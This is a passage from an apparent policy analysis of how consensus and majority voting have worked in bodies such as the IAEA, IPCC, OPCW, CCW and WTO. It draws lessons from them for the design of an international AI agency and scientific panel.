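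The OPCW's members were already divided before 2018. In November 2016 the Executive Council condemned the Syrian government's use of chemical weapons with 28 votes in favour, four against and nine abstentions. That was the minimum for a two-thirds majority of its 41 members. The 2018 vote made the split more visible and probably deeper, but requiring consensus would have let the Syrian government's main ally decide whether anyone could investigate who was responsible for chemical attacks. The OPCW's routine work continued, and in 2023 it confirmed the destruction of the last declared stockpile, which belonged to the United States.

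### An IAEA for AI?

The idea of copying the IAEA became popular in 2023. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful systems. This agency could inspect projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict deployment. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also spoke favourably of the idea.

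Supporters point out that training an advanced model takes large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors could count and track somewhat as they do uranium. The IAEA also helps its members use nuclear technology as well as inspecting them, and a similar bargain might attract countries without a large AI industry. *International AI Institutions* lists such a dual mandate among the open design questions. Rivals can also set up an inspectorate together, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they negotiated the IAEA's Statute during the Cold War.

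Opponents of the IAEA model include Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of the think tank Chatham House, who wrote *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* in 2023. The usual objections are that governments disagree on what makes an AI system dangerous, that private companies lead the field, and that finished models, unlike uranium, can be copied by anyone. *International AI Institutions* warns that analogies with organisations founded decades ago may underestimate how far governments have since turned from new treaties towards informal agreements. Microsoft takes a middle position and treats the IAEA as one of several sources of lessons.

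For voting rules, the biggest difference between the IAEA and an AI agency is which states they would inspect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five states to have nuclear weapons, and in those states the IAEA inspects only the civilian sites they volunteer. The IAEA's Board has found six states in non-compliance (Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria), none of which had nuclear weapons at the time. An AI agency would have to inspect the leading powers first, and the Board's record offers no evidence that the United States or China would accept an adverse majority vote about itself. The Baruch Plan, which failed, is a closer precedent for such an agency.

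Referral to the Security Council would not help against these two, since each could veto any sanctions. It might work against a smaller state, as it did in 2006, but only if both agreed. Even then it could be too slow, because a developer can finish a large training run in months. Inspectors began asking Iran about uranium traces in 2019, but the Board did not find non-compliance until 2025 and did not make a referral until 2026.

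The IAEA's experience is more useful for deciding how an agency should approve its public findings. Because the Board needed only a simple majority of votes cast, it could record its findings on Iran even though Russia and China objected and a third of the members abstained. The findings did not get inspectors into the bombed sites, but other governments could use them to justify their own measures. An AI agency that needed the votes of two-thirds of all its members, or agreement between the United States and China, would often be unable to publish such findings. However, the low threshold also gives governments that expect to lose these votes less reason to join.

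Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. This rule would be easy to write into an AI treaty, although both MIRI drafts reverse the default. If the September draft's fifteen-member council used the Convention's rule, stopping an inspection would take twelve votes. With the accuser and the accused excluded, only thirteen members could vote, so any two of them could let the inspection go ahead by not voting to stop it.

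The same rule would have a more drastic effect in the November draft's two-member council. If the United States requested an inspection in China, neither government could vote, so neither could block it. Each would in effect have an automatic right to inspect the other, up to the draft's limit of twenty inspections a year. That would remove the veto Baruch objected to, but both governments would have to agree to the rule in advance, and the host would still have to let inspectors in.

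## Scientific panels: the IPCC and the UN panel on AI

Besides voting on what a state has done, as inspection agencies do, an AI body would have to settle scientific questions, such as whether a new training method has made an old compute threshold unsafe. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body with 195 member governments, has assessed climate science since 1988, and its governments agree on its main findings by consensus. The UN's new scientific panel on AI does not need government approval for what it writes.

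### How the IPCC approves a report

The IPCC has three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways to limit it. Before each report, experts draft an outline, and the member governments decide whether to commission the report, what it should cover, and its schedule and budget. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the elected officers of the working group choose among them. The work then goes through six steps:

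1. The authors write a first draft from published research.
2. Outside experts comment on it, normally over eight weeks.
3. The authors revise the draft, and governments and experts comment for at least another eight weeks.
4. The authors prepare a final draft, and governments send written comments on its short "summary for policymakers".
5. Government delegates meet the authors and agree the summary line by line.
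6. The delegates accept the full report as a whole, without going through its text.

In its procedures, the IPCC (2018) uses "approval" to mean line-by-line agreement. "Acceptance" means only that governments consider the full report comprehensive, objective and balanced, and the report's cover must state that they have not approved it in detail. A final session of all member governments must also accept the summary but cannot change it.

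The authors attend the approval session to check that the summary still matches their chapters. If the delegates' wording differs from a chapter, the authors can edit the chapter, but only to make the two consistent. Critics of the IPCC have seen this as a way for politics to enter the science. In practice, the process also gives the authors some protection, because they can tell the delegates that the evidence does not support a sentence.

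### When consensus fails

The IPCC's governing principles (2013) require governments to "use all best endeavours to reach consensus". If a meeting judges that it cannot reach consensus, it can vote on procedural issues under the regulations of the World Meteorological Organization, one of the IPCC's two parent bodies, but it does not vote on the text of a report. Governments that disagree explain their views and can ask for a record of them. Scientific differences go into the report itself, and differences over policy or procedure go into the minutes.

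These rules do not settle whether a summary passes if one government still objects to a sentence. In a review the IPCC (2026) prepared for its Bangkok session, Şiir Kilkis, an elected IPCC officer, called the lack of a plan for this case "a void in the principles and procedures".

It is also unclear how a meeting judges that consensus is impossible. If that judgment needs consensus, a single government can prolong the search for consensus indefinitely. The Law of the Sea conference avoided this problem by making the judgment by a two-thirds vote.

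### What approval does to the text

Line-by-line consensus gives governments many opportunities to object. If a summary has 200 sentences and each of the 195 governments dislikes one, chosen at random, about 125 sentences would have at least one opponent. Delegates would have to negotiate each of these under consensus, whereas nearly all would pass unchanged under a two-thirds rule.

Bargaining over wording can weaken a finding. In Madrid in 1995, the scientists drafting the report proposed writing that the evidence suggested an "appreciable" human influence on the climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected, and the delegates settled on "discernible", which means only that scientists can detect the influence.

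The best-known cuts came in Berlin in April 2014, when governments were approving the summary on limiting emissions. The draft included figures that grouped countries by income and showed emissions growing fastest in upper-middle-income countries, which include China. Several developing countries feared that this grouping would influence the coming negotiations over who should cut emissions. Governments could not agree on the figures, so they removed them. In an open letter, Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, suggested calling the document a summary by policymakers instead of for them, and complained that delegates had also deleted about three-quarters of its text on international cooperation.

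The deleted figures stayed in the longer report, so governments had suppressed them only in the summary, the part that ministers and journalists read. But Mach, Freeman and colleagues compared successive drafts in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016) and found that government review generally made the summaries longer. A longer summary can still be weaker if the additions are qualifications.

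*Politics of approval*, a scholarly account of line-by-line approval, describes the process as relatively understudied. It notes that governments often receive the final draft only a day, or even an hour, before the session opens, which favours large delegations that can divide the text among specialists. Sessions also overrun, and a government cannot object once its only delegate has had to fly home. Some IPCC officers want extra delegates and a reserve day for developing countries.

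Defenders of the process argue that approval binds governments to the findings. A minister cannot easily dismiss a sentence that the ministry's own delegate agreed to, and climate negotiators can start from the IPCC's summary instead of arguing about the science again.

The record only partly supports this argument. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, Kuwait, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States refused to let the UN climate conference in Katowice "welcome" the report. However, they did not dispute particular findings. This suggests that approval makes the science harder to contest but does not oblige a government to act on it.

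### Six sessions without a timetable

Since January 2024 the IPCC's governments have been unable to agree when to publish the three main reports of their current, seventh assessment. Some, including many small island states and least developed countries, want all three ready by the end of the next "global stocktake", at the COP33 climate summit in late 2028. The Paris climate agreement requires this review of collective progress every five years. Others, including India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, want to publish one or more of the reports later.

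Both camps say they are defending developing countries. At the Addis Ababa session in October 2026, India said its concern was the meaningful participation of those countries' scientists, and Saudi Arabia said governments with few staff could not review reports on a compressed schedule. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the session reports that a climate envoy from a Pacific island state called the delay a "travesty" because islanders need the science to save lives. Some governments may also want to keep new findings out of the stocktake, but their stated reasons are plausible, so their positions alone are not enough to show this.

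The same disagreement recurred at meetings in Istanbul and Sofia in 2024 and Hangzhou in early 2025. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025) recorded that the Hangzhou session closed more than thirty hours late. In Lima that October, governments adopted a stopgap that let the authors continue working through 2026.

The provisional agenda for the next session, in Bangkok in March 2026, left out the timetable. China, India, Kenya and others objected, and governments added it on the first day, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC frustrating and disappointing meeting leaves AR7 timeline in deadlock*. They again reached no decision on the timetable.

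Delegates in Addis Ababa at least reduced the choice to four options, which Bomzan (2026) sets out in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, written for the campaign group Third World Network. The last column of the table shows which reports would be ready for COP33.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Limiting emissions | Ready for COP33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | All three |
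| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | The first two |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | Physical science only |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | All three |

Option 3 came from submissions by India and Saudi Arabia, and Russia called it ideal. Option 2, apparently a compromise, would leave out the report on limiting emissions, the one most directly relevant to new national targets. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, suspended the session without a decision.

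Governments met again online in early December. They agreed a partial budget for 2027 and put off the timetable to a session in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

More than thirty African countries had warned that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make it hard to take part online. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December meeting reports that, according to a negotiator from Chad, fewer than ten African countries managed to do so. Consensus protects the governments taking part in a meeting, but not those that cannot connect.

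### The American withdrawal

In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC, along with dozens of other international bodies. American officials had missed the Hangzhou session a year earlier. The timetable dispute began under the previous administration and continued after the withdrawal because other governments still disagreed.

The withdrawal had a larger effect on funding. The IPCC depends on voluntary contributions, and the United States had long been one of the largest donors, so its departure made the budget harder to settle. American scientists can still take part, because observer organisations, as well as governments, can nominate authors.

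It also weakens the argument that approval binds governments. The United States approved every summary in the previous assessment, which ended in 2023, but a new president could still withdraw the country three years later. IPCC membership is open to every UN member state, however, so a later administration could rejoin without the other members' permission.

### Why governments agree on findings but not on dates

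The IPCC's governments have eventually approved every summary its authors have brought to them, yet they have failed six times to agree on a schedule. Both decisions require consensus, but they allow different kinds of compromise.

Delegates who cannot agree on a sentence can soften or delete it and keep the rest of the summary. They also start from a full text that the authors have drafted from published evidence. It is harder to compromise on a schedule, because a report is either ready for the stocktake or it is not, and whether it should be is not a scientific question.

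What happens when governments fail to agree also matters. While they argue over the timetable, the authors keep working and the early dates become harder to meet. Skea said in April 2026 that publishing all the reports by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. The decision was postponed to March 2027, so the governments that wanted later publication have probably got much of what they wanted without winning a vote.

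Everyone stood to lose if governments failed to agree on a budget for 2027, because the secretariat could not have spent even the money it already had, and meetings of authors and governments would have stopped. That threat led governments to reach a deal in the early hours of 4 December, although they had linked the budget to the timetable dispute by objecting to budgets that seemed to favour one timetable. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, said that work could continue only "under very difficult conditions".

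An AI body that worked by consensus could reduce both risks in its founding treaty. The treaty could fix the publication date of each report and let the previous year's budget continue until members agreed a new one. Members would then need consensus only to change the date. The IPCC could in theory vote on its timetable if governments accepted that scheduling is procedural, but the outvoted governments might then be less willing to approve the reports.

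### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence by resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. According to Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, its 40 members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, and their term runs until February 2029. They are to report each year on what existing research shows about the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI.

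Governments influence the UN panel on AI through appointments rather than through its text. UN agencies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, the Secretary-General recommended a list of 40, and the General Assembly appointed them. Guterres stressed in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that they serve in a personal capacity. Governments hold no session to go through the report line by line, so they can criticise a finding but cannot remove it.

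The United States opposed the appointments, objecting that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate, and requested a recorded vote. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two. Paraguay joined the United States in voting no, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and China and Russia voted in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026). The other 72 member states did not vote.

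| Rule | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of those voting | 60 of 119 | Passes |
| Two-thirds of those voting | 80 of 119 | Passes |
| Two-thirds of all members | 129 of 193 | Fails |
| Consensus | No objection | Fails |

Under the IPCC's usual practice, the United States, home to the leading AI companies, could have prevented the panel from starting work. Instead, the vote produced a panel that most governments support but the United States does not. That may limit what the panel can learn, because American companies own much of the evidence about the most advanced models and have no duty to share it with the UN.

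Because the panel is independent of governments, its members must also resolve their own disagreements. If all 40 had to endorse every sentence, one scientist could block a finding, much as one government can at the IPCC. A majority rule would avoid this but could hide a well-founded minority view, unless the panel published that view alongside its main conclusion.

### Oxford's proposal for a two-thirds rule

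While governments were still negotiating the panel's design, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) suggested an arrangement between full independence and line-by-line consensus. Morse, Trager and Lall wrote it for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research programme at the University of Oxford.

In their design, an Expert Committee of 15 to 20 specialists without direct ties to industry or government would write an annual report. The General Assembly would elect 40 states to three-year terms on an Advisory Council, which would review the report. The Council would aim for consensus but could decide by a two-thirds majority.

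The experts' wording would be the default. Any state could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the text would require the support of two-thirds of the Council. Morse and colleagues compare the footnotes to treaty reservations, which let a state join a treaty while rejecting particular paragraphs.

If the two-thirds requirement applies to all 40 members, a decision needs 27 votes and 14 states can block it. The table shows what those 14 states could do at each stage.

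| Decision | Votes needed | What 14 opposing states can do |
|---|---|---|
| Add a footnote | 1 | Nothing |
| Change the experts' text | 27 | Keep the text as it is |
| Approve the whole report | 27 | Withhold approval |

The rule protects the experts well against amendments. A state that wanted to delete a figure like those in the 2014 dispute would need 26 others to agree, whereas at the IPCC it only has to keep objecting.

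The rule in the last row is a weak point because fourteen states could block the whole report to force through changes that they lacked the 27 votes to pass. Morse and colleagues do not explain what would happen to a report that was not approved. Publishing the report unless two-thirds of the Council voted against it would solve the problem. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule for challenge inspections. The proposal still limits the damage by letting smaller groups of experts publish their own reports twice a year, at first as preliminary drafts, without the Council's approval.

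Morse and colleagues give three main reasons for choosing two-thirds over consensus. AI changes much faster than the subjects of most scientific panels, so a yearly report cannot wait for long negotiations. The panel would also cover a broader range of issues than the IPCC, giving governments more to disagree about. Finally, they point out that the General Assembly and the IAEA require two-thirds on important matters. This comparison fits the Assembly better than the IAEA, whose Board needs only a simple majority to find a state in non-compliance.

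They still want governments to have some say, because they expect states to publicise and use a report those states have approved. The experts would face a stricter rule than the governments, since the Expert Committee would have to agree the annual report by consensus. Consensus should be easier to reach because the committee would also be expected to include every credible position in the report.

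The Assembly created a 40-member panel of individuals instead of the council of states, so the Oxford voting rule has never been tried.

### Publishing the disagreement

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, also involves no vote on the text. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the UK's AI Security Institute provides the staff. About thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated representatives to advise the writers, but the writers decide the content.

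Where experts disagree, the report describes the disagreement. The first full edition, in January 2025, described researchers' very different views on how soon AI might escape human control, without attempting a single estimate. IPCC authors are also supposed to record well-supported minority views, but governments approve the IPCC's summary line by line and can bargain over which of those views appear in it.

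This method prevents any one person or government from blocking a finding, but it can leave policymakers with a list of opinions and little help in choosing among them. It also does not guarantee political support. The United States declined to back the second edition in February 2026. The report still appeared on schedule, which it might not have done under consensus.

The resolution that created the UN panel also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual two-day meeting where governments, companies and others discuss the panel's findings. Camelli and de Mooij call it a "non-negotiating format" in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Its two co-chairs, who represented El Salvador and Estonia at the first meeting in July 2026, summarise the discussion in their own names. Governments therefore have no text to block and make no commitments.

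Camelli and de Mooij want the Dialogue to produce a negotiated "roadmap" with annexes on matters such as testing advanced models. Governments would then have to decide how to adopt it. If they chose consensus, a single state could hold up the whole package, as has happened in disarmament talks.

### Speed against government ownership

The IPCC chose authors for its current assessment in August 2025, and under most of the options being considered, the first of the main reports would appear 33 months later, in May 2028. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed for a given AI capability, which would amount to about a twentyfold drop over that period. If an AI panel took as long, a compute threshold that it considered safe at the start could be far too high by the time governments approved the text.

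Drafting and review take up much of this time, so an IPCC report would still be slow without line-by-line approval. The two rounds of comments alone normally take sixteen weeks. Under MIRI's September draft, an emergency limit lasts thirty days, which is too short for even one such round. A panel advising that Council would need to publish brief assessments within days and correct them later.

Government approval is more valuable when a finding has to hold for years and many states must act on it. Climate negotiators can still use a summary from 2021 because the basic physics has not changed. An assessment of what the newest AI models can do may be out of date within months, so governments would gain less from spending a week on its wording.

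Requiring governments to approve scientific findings may also do more harm in a body that sets binding limits. If a state could remove a finding that a type of training was dangerous, it could weaken the case for a limit before the Council voted, even if the Council decided by simple majority. Experts could instead publish on a fixed date, with governments free to attach objections, and the Council could vote separately on whether to change the limit. A government with a large AI industry would keep its voting rights under the treaty, but it could not stop other governments from reading the evidence before the vote.

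## Disarmament and trade bodies that work by consensus

One government can delay a report at the IPCC, but in disarmament talks that work by consensus, it can stop negotiations from starting. The clearest example, which directly concerns AI, is the talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have held these talks since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. 128 states have joined the treaty.

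The president of the treaty's 2001 review conference said that the parties had always worked by consensus and that "no decisions have been taken by vote", according to the United Nations' *Final Document* (2001).

The CCW regulates each type of weapon in a separate protocol, which binds only the states that accept it. A government that dislikes a proposed protocol could therefore let it pass and not join. If it blocks the protocol, it is probably worried about indirect effects. The protocol might restrain its allies, shrink the market for its arms exports, or give critics a standard to hold it to.

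### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

The parties agreed in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, first met on the subject in May 2014, and set up a formal group of experts in 2016. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating binding rules, but the parties agreed only to continue discussions. They settled on seven days of meetings for 2019 because Russia objected to ten. In 2019 they endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles.

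The next attempt came at the review conference of December 2021. The United States preferred a voluntary code of conduct, and Russia and India also opposed a treaty. Governments again agreed "merely to continue discussions", according to Cyprus Mail's *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021).

In 2023 the experts received the more specific task of working to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be. That wording let supporters of a treaty and of a voluntary code work on the same text.

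The group finished in the early hours of 5 September 2026. The Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the talks, welcomed the agreed text as an important step, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the report significantly watered down but noted that a record number of states now supported negotiating binding rules.

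### The review conference of November 2026

Those states took their case to the next review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia held up the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol.

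Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the proposed mandate as it changed during the week.

| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
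| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes "prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument |

Both the United States and Russia weakened the text, but Russia reportedly raised the last objections. It would not accept the word "negotiate" or the reference to prohibitions and restrictions. The head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and part of this account relies on what delegates said about closed meetings. News agencies and the Swiss government, which chaired the conference, confirm the outcome.

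The two governments gave different reasons. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Most participating governments replied that those laws were not written with automated targeting in mind.

The majority made nearly all the concessions because the default outcome favored governments that wanted no rules. The experts had finished their work, so the talks would have ended without a new mandate. Any supporter of a treaty could also have blocked the final text, but it would have gained nothing inside the CCW by doing so.

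The result still goes a little further than the 2023 mandate, because the experts must now draft an instrument instead of a set of elements for one. They have until the end of 2028, and governments will then decide whether the instrument should be legally binding. Both the draft and that decision require consensus, so an opponent has at least two more chances to block a treaty.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", although Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

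### How large was the majority?

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The votes show how isolated the objectors are, although the measures put to a vote were much weaker than a treaty.

| Year | For, against, abstaining | Share of all 193 members in favour | What the resolution did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152, 4, 11 | 79% | Asked the Secretary-General for a report |
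| 2024 | 166, 3, 15 | 86% | Set up talks in New York |
| 2025 | 164, 6, 7 | 85% | Urged CCW parties to finish their work, "with a view to future negotiations" |

All three resolutions would have passed even if they had needed three-quarters of the whole membership. In 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the First Committee, where members vote on disarmament texts before the full Assembly does (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The number in favour in the same committee a year earlier was 156.

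Russia voted against the resolution in all three years in the table. India voted against it in the first year, and the United States only in 2025. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the six votes against in 2025 came from Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. China abstained, so none of the three largest military powers voted in favour that year.

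The change in American policy did not affect the Assembly's result, but in bodies that work by consensus it gave Russia a powerful partner, which makes blocking less embarrassing for both countries.

The majority for binding rules is smaller. During the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. If all 98 were parties to the CCW, they made up 77% of its 128 members. That would have met a two-thirds requirement (86 votes) and narrowly met a three-quarters requirement (96 votes). But some states that are only "open" to negotiations might abstain, and three abstentions would bring the total below three-quarters.

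### Taking a blocked text to the General Assembly

Supporters of a blocked treaty can move it to a body that votes, as they did with the nuclear test ban in 1996. Negotiators had worked on the treaty for more than two years in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that decides by consensus. India rejected the text, partly because it set no timetable for nuclear disarmament, and also prevented the Conference from forwarding it to the UN General Assembly. Australia then submitted an identical text directly to the Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to three, with five abstentions.

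The manoeuvre saved the text, and the treaty's organisation went on to build a worldwide network of sensors that detects nuclear explosions. India still has a veto, because it is one of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it takes effect. India and Pakistan, which have never signed, tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

The Arms Trade Treaty, which sets conditions for exporting conventional weapons, also went to a vote in the UN General Assembly after consensus failed, with more success. The United States had made consensus a condition of its support for the negotiations. On 28 March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final text. Five days later the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to three, with 23 abstentions, and the United States voted in favour. The treaty took effect at the end of 2014 because it needed only fifty ratifications, from any states.

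China, India and Russia abstained. China joined in 2020, so a power that abstains at first may still join later. Russia and India have not joined, and the United States signed but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify.

In both cases, negotiators had already produced a nearly finished treaty under consensus, and most of the important states had helped to write it. Governments do not yet have such a text on autonomous weapons, so if supporters went to the Assembly now, they would have to negotiate one there. The Assembly has some experience of the subject, since its 2024 resolution led to informal talks in New York in May 2025. Officials from 96 countries attended, according to Human Rights Watch (2025).

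### Negotiating without the objectors

Supporters can also leave the UN process and negotiate among themselves. In May 1996 the CCW's parties agreed by consensus to tighten the rules on landmines but did not ban them. That October Canada invited willing governments to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines by the end of 1997.

The rules for the landmine ban negotiations in Oslo allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea. Because the rules did not require consensus, it could not block the treaty to get them, and it withdrew. In December, only fourteen months after Canada's invitation, 122 governments signed a ban without exceptions.

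Talks on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets, took a similar course. Six governments asked the CCW's 2006 review conference for negotiations and quickly gathered 27 supporters. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring group, reported that the European Union proposed an expert group that would only make recommendations, even though 17 of the 27 supporters were EU members. Norway then started separate talks, and 107 governments adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008.

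The CCW went on discussing a weaker protocol that would have banned only older cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China, which together held most of the world's stocks, supported the idea. In 2011 about fifty states refused to accept the protocol because they thought it would undermine the stricter Dublin ban, and the consensus rule allowed them to block it.

The table compares the four treaties.

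| Treaty | How supporters got round the block | Major powers outside |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban (1996) | General Assembly vote | Not in force; India never signed, and China, Russia and the United States have signed but are not bound by ratification |
| Arms trade (2013) | General Assembly vote | India, Russia, United States |
| Anti-personnel mines (1997) | Separate negotiations | China, India, Russia, United States |
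| Cluster munitions (2008) | Separate negotiations | China, India, Russia, United States |

### Thirty years without a treaty

The Conference on Disarmament has not produced a treaty since it lost control of the test ban negotiations in 1996. Its 65 members include all the nuclear-armed states. They need consensus on both the content of any treaty and a programme of work, which expires at the end of each year, so a government can prevent negotiations by withholding its agreement to the programme until the year ends.

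The main item on the agenda of the Conference on Disarmament has been a ban on making more uranium and plutonium for nuclear weapons. The members agreed to negotiate on it in 1998, but the talks lasted only a few weeks. They agreed again in 2009, but Pakistan blocked the start of work. It objects that a ban on new production would leave existing stocks untouched and preserve India's advantage. China and Russia have also wanted talks on weapons in space, which the United States has resisted.

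Other governments keep asking the Conference to take on work anyway. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 177 to 2 to invite it to set up a working group on an arms race in space "as early as possible".

An AI body could avoid part of this problem by letting its programme of work continue until members agreed to change it. A government could still block the final treaty, but only after negotiations, when everyone could see the text it was rejecting.

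### The WTO's missing judges

The World Trade Organization (WTO) shows how requiring consensus on appointments can disable a body whose other decisions are almost impossible to block. A panel first rules on a trade dispute between governments, and either side can appeal to the Appellate Body, which should have seven members. Before 1995, under the earlier trade agreement, the losing government could block a panel's ruling by withholding consensus. Under WTO rules, a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

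But the founders kept ordinary consensus for choosing Appellate Body judges. In 2016 the United States blocked a second term for one of them, and from 2017 it blocked all new appointments. Successive American administrations complained that the Appellate Body exceeded its powers, missed its deadlines and treated its own earlier rulings as binding precedents. Some other governments agreed with parts of this criticism but did not want to shut the body down.

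Each appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body needs three judges. In December 2019 only one remained, and that judge's term ended in November 2020. The body has had no members since. By early 2026 the United States had rejected a proposal to begin filling the seats more than ninety times, although 130 of the WTO's 166 members supported it.

The vacancies restored losing governments' old veto, because a panel's ruling cannot take effect during an appeal and a body without judges cannot decide one. In 2022, a panel ruled for the European Union against Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore, and Indonesia appealed within two weeks. The United States also appealed rulings against its steel and aluminium tariffs.

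In 2020, the EU, China and other WTO members set up a substitute for the WTO's Appellate Body and agreed to send appeals in disputes with each other to arbitrators. More than fifty WTO members now take part, including Japan and the United Kingdom, but the United States and India do not. Like the landmine treaty, this arrangement works among those who join but does not bind countries that object.

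The WTO's founding agreement allows a vote when consensus fails, and some lawyers proposed appointing judges that way. Members did not try this, because the rules on disputes specifically require consensus and many governments feared that the United States would ignore the new judges or leave the organization.

The choice of Director-General is a similar weak point in MIRI's November draft. A clause keeping the incumbent in office until the United States and China chose a successor would prevent a vacancy, but it would also let either government keep a sympathetic Director-General in place by blocking a successor. Having members appoint the Director-General by a two-thirds vote, as in the September draft, would prevent such blocking but might drive one of the two powers away from the agreement.

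### Do powerful states ignore treaties they opposed?

Defenders of consensus argue that a treaty adopted over the main military powers' objections may not change what those powers do. The weapons treaties give this argument considerable support. Russia has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine. Both sides in that war have used cluster munitions, and the United States supplied some of Ukraine's. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which the General Assembly launched and a conference adopted by vote, had 74 parties by October 2025, none of them nuclear-armed.

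A powerful country that stays outside a treaty can also weaken its members' commitment. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, moved to leave the landmine treaty. They argued that it was no longer safe to give up a weapon that Russia was free to use.

Still, these treaties greatly changed the practice of the states that joined. Parties to the landmine ban have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The United Kingdom, which had used cluster munitions in Iraq in 2003, gave them up in 2008. American practice also moved towards the landmine ban for many years, although the United States had stopped exporting mines before the treaty existed. But in 2024 it decided to send some to Ukraine.

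Treaties made by consensus have a better record of including the great powers. China, Russia and the United States all accepted the CCW's 1995 ban on blinding lasers, and no army is confirmed to have used such a weapon to blind enemy soldiers since. Governments adopted that ban before the weapon was in wide use, and many now want to do the same with autonomous weapons. The Conference on Disarmament also negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention by consensus, and the United States and Russia later destroyed their declared stockpiles.

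However, consensus does not guarantee compliance. Russia accepted the CCW's tightened rules on mines, but investigators have accused its forces of breaking them in Ukraine. The laser ban may have held partly because armies saw little use for the weapon, whereas they already consider autonomous drones very useful.

The value of bypassing a state that objects to an AI treaty depends on what the treaty regulates. A ban on landmines protects civilians in the countries that join it, even if Russia does not join. Common rules for testing AI systems could likewise help the countries that adopt them. A ban on superintelligence would achieve much less if the United States or China did not join.

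### When the voting rule was not the problem

The Conference on Disarmament completed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992 under the same consensus rule it has used in the thirty years since the test ban. The WTO also filled its judges' seats by consensus for two decades. Consensus made both bodies vulnerable to a determined objector, but it cannot by itself explain why one appeared, because the rule stayed the same while politics changed.

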